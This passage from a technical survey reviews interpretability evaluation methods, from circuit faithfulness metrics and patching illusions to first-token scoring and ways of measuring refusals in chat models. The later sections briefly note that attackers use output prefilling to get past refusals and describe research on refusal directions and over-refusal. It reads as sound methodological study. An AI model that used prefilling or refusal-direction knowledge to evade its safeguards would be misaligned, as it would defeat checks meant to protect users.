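3. Run the original prompts again, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.
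4. Divide the average logit difference from step 3 by the average from step 1.

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} = 87\%$$

The averages in step 2 keep what the reference sentences have in common, such as their grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but remove what varies, including which name appears twice. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros would remove both kinds of information. A circuit tested with averages therefore only has to select one of two names, while a circuit tested with zeros also has to predict that a name comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

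Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler wrote its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros breaks the model, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they tested three search algorithms that rely on activations from other inputs, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit for ablation with other inputs' activations, and made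 all three algorithms score connections, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

### How each choice moves the score

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) outside the circuit instead of whole heads (nodes) | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from a single reference prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average (mean ablation) | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
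| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over a larger reference set | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages | Much higher |

Although the circuit's components stayed the same, some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name.

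The choice between nodes and edges matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. In a test on heads, every head in the circuit can still send its output to every other, including along connections the researchers never claimed were important. Ablating edges cuts those extra connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and also restricted the circuit to its specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this test was stricter. This version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Presumably the extra connections, on balance, weakened the model's preference for the right name.

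The score rose steadily with the size of the reference set. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, so a larger set would probably have given the same circuit a better score.

The order of averaging matters because the full model's logit difference is very small on some prompts. For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and the circuit has 3.6, or 90%. On a second prompt, the full model has 0.2 and the circuit has 1.0, or 500%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.3/2.1, or 110%, while averaging the percentages gives 295%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

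Even without those outliers, the middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points. Scores were also higher when the sentence named the giver first ("John and Mary... John gave") than when it named the recipient first. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others, even though it explains the model's behavior poorly on both.

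Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, ablating edges with average activations gave a much better score than ablating them with resampled ones. For a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, accuracy was 0% with resampling and far higher with averages. The 0% is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems, because the resampled activations came from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers who found the circuit also wanted only to locate where the model recalls the sport, and never claimed that the circuit could do the whole task.

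### Negative components and the MIB benchmark

Some components lower the logit difference, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the right name. Leaving them out of a circuit raises its score. Suppose the helpful heads together add 5.5 to the logit difference and the suppressing heads subtract 2, so the full model has a logit difference of 3.5. (Real contributions don't add up this neatly.) A circuit with every helpful head and no suppressing heads would score 5.5/3.5, or 157%.

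Readers can at least tell from a score of 157% that something is missing. If the researchers also left out helpful heads worth 2, the two omissions would cancel and the circuit would score exactly 100%, despite lacking more than a third of the helpful contribution and all of the suppression. Conmy and colleagues found that a search that maximizes the logit difference leaves out suppressing heads.

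Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, point out that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help a model do a task. The other is to find every component that affects the task, whether it helps or hurts. They start from one formula:

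$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. They then compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

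$C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures recovered performance, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from the full model, and 0 is best. A circuit with $f = 1.4$ raises CPR more than one with $f = 0.6$, but both raise CMD by the same amount. CMD therefore penalizes a method that overshoots by dropping suppressing heads. CMD misses omissions whose effects cancel exactly, but they are unlikely to cancel at all ten circuit sizes.

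Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ also changes what a percentage means. If the ablation uses prompts with the opposite answer, the fully ablated model might have a logit difference of −3.5 while the full model has +3.5. A circuit with no preference between the two answers then scores 50%. The same circuit scores 0% under the formula Wang and colleagues used, so scores from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

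Mueller and colleagues' results also show that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how closely the search method matches the test. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch, reached 0.03 with activations from contrasting prompts and 0.28 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the evaluation also used contrasting prompts.

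Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to implement a known circuit for the same task, so they could check directly which edges each method recovered. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the version with averages scored 0.78 and the version with contrasting prompts 0.73, even though averages had given a CMD roughly nine times as high. Patching each edge exactly, without the gradient shortcut, had the best CMD of all on GPT-2 (0.02) but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random circuits. These are different models, and exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, but a low CMD clearly doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

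### Does one dataset pick out one mechanism?

All of these scores assume there is one mechanism to find. Researchers usually average each component's importance over all prompts and report one circuit. If the model handles some prompts differently, averaging hides the difference.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt places several objects in labeled boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits containing 5% of the model's edges and scored each circuit on both tasks using the MIB benchmark's formula.

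| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is mostly the addition and entity binding circuits combined. Of its edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A reader who saw only its faithfulness scores would think it was an excellent account of a single mechanism.

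Variants of one task are easier to mix by accident than tasks as different as addition and boxes, so Rai and colleagues also compared variants, such as sentences with two people and with three. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and a little more. Rai and colleagues set their threshold for failure by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for differences that would appear if they ran the search again.

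Repeated searches for the same circuit can return largely different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands shared about 37% of their combined edges on average. Circuits from repeated searches within the same band shared only 38%, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence of specialization.

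The circuits also did much the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band's circuit to the edges common to all bands, and this improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and they could distinguish the two using the tests. Circuits with little overlap can therefore carry out the same mechanism, and a single circuit can contain two. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is much more informative than counting shared edges.

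Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the choice between components and edges affects the score, but in the opposite direction from what Miller and colleagues found. Keeping all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. In Miller and colleagues' results for the indirect object circuit, the looser test gave the lower score. No general correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

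### Causal tracing and fact editing

A good score can also fail to support the next step in an argument. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT models, is a well-documented case. The researcher takes a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers where this recovers much of the probability appear to carry the fact.

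Meng and colleagues used these results to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. It works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and traced each one. Many appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where the editing methods normally make their changes. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers, and measured success with a rewrite score:

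$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

For example, if an edit raises the probability that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or 97%.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

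These correlations need some care because nearly every edit succeeded. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer. But edits succeeded almost everywhere, including at layers where tracing found little, and that is the problem for the original argument.

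Hase and colleagues also checked whether tracing would do better with four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The clearest positive relationship came from a rather artificial task, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the same kind of noise that causal tracing uses. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than choosing the layer from tracing results.

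One reply, which Hase and colleagues largely accept, is that locating a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing looks for where the model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, which may not be where a change in the weights best alters the answer. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, the tracing results could be entirely correct. Tracing had also drawn attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

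Many studies test a claim about where a model stores something by changing that part and seeing whether the behavior changes. If the same change would have worked almost anywhere, its success is very little evidence for the chosen location. To use editing as evidence, researchers would have to show that it works better there than elsewhere.

### How a patch can create its own pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer an explanation of why edits work in so many layers. Their explanation comes from a problem they found in subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, often its value along a single direction.

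Suppose a layer's activation has just two numbers, $(a, b)$. In normal use, $a$ is 1 when Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 when John's does, while $b$ is always 0. Later layers use only $b$, so they get no information about the order of the names from this layer. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, $a$ is causally disconnected and $b$ is dormant.

Now patch from a Mary-first sentence, $(1, 0)$, into a John-first sentence, $(-1, 0)$, along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have values of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along that direction, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds this difference:

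$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The value of $b$ is now 1, which never happens in normal use. If later layers respond to a positive $b$ as they would to a Mary-first sentence, the output changes as if the patch had swapped the order of the names. Patching $a$ alone or replacing the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, and patching $b$ alone leaves $(-1, 0)$. None of these patches changes the output, because $b$ stays at 0. The diagonal patch uses the variation in $a$ to make $b$ positive, which activates a pathway that the model wasn't using.

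Real MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a desired way. They wanted to swap the information about which name came first so that the model would choose the wrong name. One of their two measures of success, the fractional logit difference decrease, is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names tie, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. The other, interchange accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the model's prediction switches to the wrong name.

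| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

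The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Its effect is sizable, but most of it disappears when the researchers remove a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the layer could not have learned anything about names, and still found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect.

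They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that intervention, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. This would explain Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit can create a new pathway in an MLP that never stored the fact.

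In the experiments on facts, the metric tracked behavior because the patched model did give the other answer. The dispute was over whether changing the answer by patching a direction shows that the model normally uses that direction to produce the answer. The name task is less clear-cut because the MLP patch removed almost half of the logit difference but changed only 4.2% of the predictions.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

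Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, regard a figure as low as 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name gets the rest, the logit difference has halved but the answer is the same. The warning is fair, but it fits this case poorly because the model starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, and 46.7% of that is 1.6. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

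Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that works for only one pair may only force one particular answer, and it would be surprising if DAS couldn't find such a direction. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used different names and templates from the training sentences.

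Wu and colleagues' most technical argument is that the test can classify a correct direction as an illusion. They use a toy network with which Makelov and colleagues had illustrated such illusions. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the output ignores and patched again, the output was only 1.8, a drop that counts as evidence of an illusion under the test.

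Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues got 1.8 by using it at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the gap larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the gap smaller.) Even with rescaling, the test doesn't work in the toy network, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so once the ignored part is removed, every direction that had any effect becomes the same one. The test is more useful in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

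Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the network's geometry, and note that activations will naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this, since rotating the coordinates of their toy network can make the "illusory" direction look like the real one. They call the MLP direction illusory because they treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units, and because they consider it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains signals that happen to cancel out.

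The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods like DAS on the residual stream, where a patch can't bypass the signal the model is already using. They also recommend checking any direction these methods find by more than its effect on the output.

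## From first-token scores to what the model writes

Most of the patching and circuit scores described so far come from a single position, the one where the answer begins. This is enough for the indirect object task, because the name is one token long. Chat models rarely answer so briefly. A chat model may begin its answer to a multiple-choice question with "Sure! The answer is", which puts the option letter several tokens later. It may also refuse, or name one option and then reason its way to a different one. A first-token score doesn't capture any of this, because researchers compute it before the model has written anything.

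### When two options hold 2% of the probability

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.018 as its first token and "B" a probability of 0.002. Researchers often rescale such numbers so that the permitted options add up to one:

$$\frac{0.018}{0.018 + 0.002} = 90\%$$

A paper could then report that the model chooses A with 90% probability, even though 98% of the probability is on tokens other than A and B, so the model will almost certainly start with something else. A model that gave "A" 0.90 and "B" 0.10 would get the same score, because rescaling, like the logit difference, keeps only the ratio of the two probabilities.

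Even if the model always sticks with an opening "A" or "B", its final answer could be A anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8% of the time, depending on what follows the other openings. The 90% figure is a good estimate only if the model chooses A just as often after "Sure" as it does when it starts with a bare letter.

A simple safeguard is to report the options' total probability next to the rescaled score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call this total the option mass and treat a median below one half as a warning. In the example, the option mass is 2%. Researchers can't always compute it for commercial models, because many providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of simulating survey answers with language models, notes that this can leave some options without a probability. One of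 the methods it tests restricts the model's vocabulary to the permitted options. Every option then has a score, but the option mass is always 100%, so it can't be used as a warning.

### The 2024 measurements

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often first-token scores and written answers disagree. They tested six chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Their questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and OpinionQA, which turns opinion surveys into prompts. They kept 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders.

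To identify which option each written survey answer chose, they fine-tuned a classifier on hand-labeled responses. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching. The first-token choice differed from the written one 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch (the smallest model refused to answer 51.4% of the questions), but many mismatches occurred without a refusal.

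On MMLU, they also compared how accurate each model looked under the two methods.

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

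For the first version of Mistral 7B, the two accuracies are within a point of each other even though the answers differ on about one question in seven. These mismatches may be acceptable in a benchmark, where only the average matters, but they are more of a problem in a patching experiment, which depends on what the model does on each prompt.

Stricter instructions, such as asking the model to start with a single letter, usually reduced the mismatch without removing it. Giving an example of the format could increase the mismatch. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as Llama 2 70B's choice about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

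In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are also more stable than first-token answers. They reordered the options, added typos and swapped words, then measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same one. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B usually starts with the option letter, and both its entropies were 0.52.

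Gemma 7B tends to begin with "Answer:", so Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried scoring its third token. This made the score slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text the model wrote. They made a similar adjustment for Llama 2, with the same result.

All of these models are from 2023 or early 2024, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about any current model. But the rates show how much mismatch can vary between models that people used in the same way at the same time.

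### Newer chat models

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model's most probable first token was an option letter. They repeated the count with prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. Their prefix was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

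| Model | MMLU | MMLU with prefilling | SciQ (science questions) | SciQ with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

Option scores can be informative even when a model rarely puts a letter first. Llama-3.1-8B put a letter first on only 2.4% of the SciQ questions, but its highest-scoring letter was correct on 97.1% of them. The same method can also fail badly. Gemma-2-9B's highest-scoring letter was correct on 31.8% of the SciQ questions without the prefix and 98.3% with it. Someone who saw only the 31.8% would conclude that the model knew very little science.

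The first token can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token method counts as choosing A. Prefilling makes this error less likely, but it also changes the behavior being measured. When the reply already begins by announcing an answer, the model has less opportunity to refuse or hedge, and attackers use the same technique to get past refusals. A prefilled score is therefore better evidence of which option a model favors than of how it would respond to a user.

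Guo and colleagues found a different failure in Qwen3 and several other models. They quoted a multiple-choice question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get the question right after seeing only a short note, and to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B first answered the quoted question with "A", then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line. The scoring method used only the probabilities of the five numbers in the first position, so it still produced a forecast even though those numbers together held about five trillionths of the probability there.

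This was common. The median option mass was below one half in all nine models and below 0.4% in eight of them. When Guo and colleagues deleted the instruction from the quoted question, the three Qwen3 models they tested no longer began their answers with a letter. The prompt formats for Mistral and Falcon left out a final space, so those models often produced whitespace first. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so a first-token score couldn't distinguish them.

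A shared first token can also make the option mass high when the score is useless. For a prompt that asks a model to rate summaries, adding a space before each rating raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.001% to 99.4%. The increase came entirely from the space token, which all five ratings now shared.

The researchers evaluated the forecasts using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Averaged over three Qwen3 models and 240 passages, the original forecasts scored 0.493. With the prefix "Out of 100 such readers, about", they scored 0.615. The improvement is real but modest, and the forecasts' average squared error was still slightly worse than always predicting 50%.

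On average over four models, the forecasts written in the models' text ranked the passages less well than the prefilled scores did. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages. The text is still the right measure of what the models tell a user, but if a researcher wants to know what information a model has, a probability can reveal distinctions that are lost to rounding in the written answer.

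### Low option mass with a useful score

Guo and colleagues also tested lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating how confident a model is. One of its methods prompts the model to label its own answer "(A) True" or "(B) False" and measures the probability of the token "True". The Qwen3 models usually began their responses with a letter instead. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 in 100 million, and the method's average AUROC for identifying correct answers was 0.473.

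Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.860, with no change to the prompt or the position. The reason is probably that

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})} + \log\big(P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})\big)$$

The second term is the log of the option mass, which can vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. Rescaling removes this term. Here, the same step that had made the 90% score misleading recovered a usable signal. It didn't make the reader forecasts usable, though the researchers had rescaled those too. Option mass was tiny in both experiments, so it could indicate a possible problem but not whether the score worked. To determine that, the researchers had to compare the scores with the correct answers.

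### Reasoning models

Guo and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. A reasoning model normally writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its first token belongs to the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which classifies refusals and other stock replies from first-token probabilities, inserts an empty thinking block and scores the token after it. The scored token then belongs to the answer, but the model has skipped the reasoning it would do in normal use.

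A first token may also have little effect on the final answer in a long response. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens and checked whether the finished answers were correct. In a base model, accuracy fell from 70.0% after the most probable token to 55.3% after the twentieth. Gemma4-31B-it, a more recent model, put nearly all its probability on one token, yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever of the 20 it started with. A patch that changes such a model's first token might not change its final answer.

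### Refusal as a test case

Refusals seem well suited to first-token scoring, because chat models often open them with stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to estimate whether a model would refuse without generating its answer. For each model family they chose a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of opening tokens. For Llama 3 the set contained only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen it contained "I" and "As", as in "As an AI". Their refusal metric is the log-odds of starting with one of these tokens:

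$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\mathcal{R}}}{1 - P_{\mathcal{R}}}, \qquad P_{\mathcal{R}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} P(t)$$

The metric is zero when the refusal tokens together have half the total probability. Unlike a two-option score, it takes the whole vocabulary into account. For example, if "A" has a probability of 0.018 and "B" has a probability of 0.002, the log-odds of "A" are −4.0, but its logit difference from "B" is +2.2.

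Arditi and colleagues used the metric to filter their validation and test prompts and to compare interventions quickly on the validation set. They dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above zero. This is a sensible way to get clear examples, but it also removes any harmful request that the model refuses with an unusual opening. The metric will therefore probably look more accurate on the remaining prompts than on requests in general.

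The final results are based on answers the models wrote, up to 512 tokens long, rather than on the metric. Each answer received two scores. The refusal score depends on whether any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", appears anywhere in the text. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

The two scores can disagree, and Arditi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of disagreement. One model, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. That answer contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. Another answer began by refusing and then provided the harmful material. The phrase search counts it as a refusal, and a first-token score would probably do the same.

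In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) criticize using opening tokens to detect refusal. They point out that "I can do that! Here's ..." starts with a refusal token but isn't a refusal, and that "Here's why I cannot help..." is a refusal that starts with a different token. Their examples show how the first-token metric can fail, but not how often. They call the method substring matching, although searching the finished text for refusal phrases is a separate measure that would classify both examples correctly.

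### Checking a refusal proxy against 11,000 answers

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measured the accuracy of a related proxy, the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its response with the three tokens of "I can't". This proxy distinguishes refusals from responses like "I can do that", but it misses refusals that start with "I'm sorry".

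The model responded to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a language model and human reviewers labeled the full responses. The model refused 3,516 of the prompts. The proxy covered about 88% of the refusals, but its AUROC on a balanced sample was only 0.764, which means it would rank a refused prompt and an answered one in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

The averages made the proxy look better. On a set of 2,500 harmful prompts, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, and the model refused 62.7% of all the harmful prompts. A researcher who compared only these two numbers would think the proxy was nearly perfect.

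Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of which were refusals of harmful requests. They also tried removing examples that seemed to have unintended effects, using either an automatic rule or human review. They evaluated each version with both the proxy and a judge model that read up to 30 tokens of the answer.

| Version | Average correctness from the proxy (5,000 prompts) | Accuracy from the judge (200 prompts) |
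|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| Automatic filtering | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Filtering with human review | 86.7% | 84.0% |

Every fine-tuned version scored better than the original on the proxy but worse in the judge's ratings. Both methods ranked the version with human review highest of the three fine-tuned versions. The original and the first fine-tuned version differed by only 11 of the 200 judged answers, so the reversal could partly be chance. But there is also a specific reason to doubt the proxy's improvement. The researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the training data to match their proxy, and training on that phrase can raise the score without making the model better at deciding when to refuse.

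### Classifying the finished text

Generating the full answer solves the first-token problem, but researchers still have to decide whether the answer is a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compared phrase matching with human labels on 50 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) did the same for 200 answers from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that researchers often use to measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Each study also tested a trained classifier.

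| Study | Phrase matching: accuracy | Phrase matching: refusals found | Trained classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 68% | 36% | 86% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 56.4% | 90.0% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | not given | 96.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that phrase matching is less reliable for reasoning models. In their test of one model, it missed most refusals but never mislabeled another answer as a refusal. Their percentages fit a small sample of 25 refusals and 25 other answers, which would mean phrase matching found 9 of the 25 refusals. Phrase matching also missed 41 of 94 refusals across the 32 models, mostly because the models declined in indirect language, so the weakness isn't confined to reasoning models.

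Phrase matching does better on XSTest. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using it there, citing earlier work in which it came close to human judgments. The paper also warns against measuring over-refusal with a harm classifier such as Llama Guard. If the request is harmless, a helpful answer and a refusal are both safe, so a harm classifier has little basis for distinguishing them. In tests on fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did. The original base model was an exception (3.2% with Llama Guard 3, 0.4% with phrase matching), perhaps because the model didn't use standard refusal phrases.

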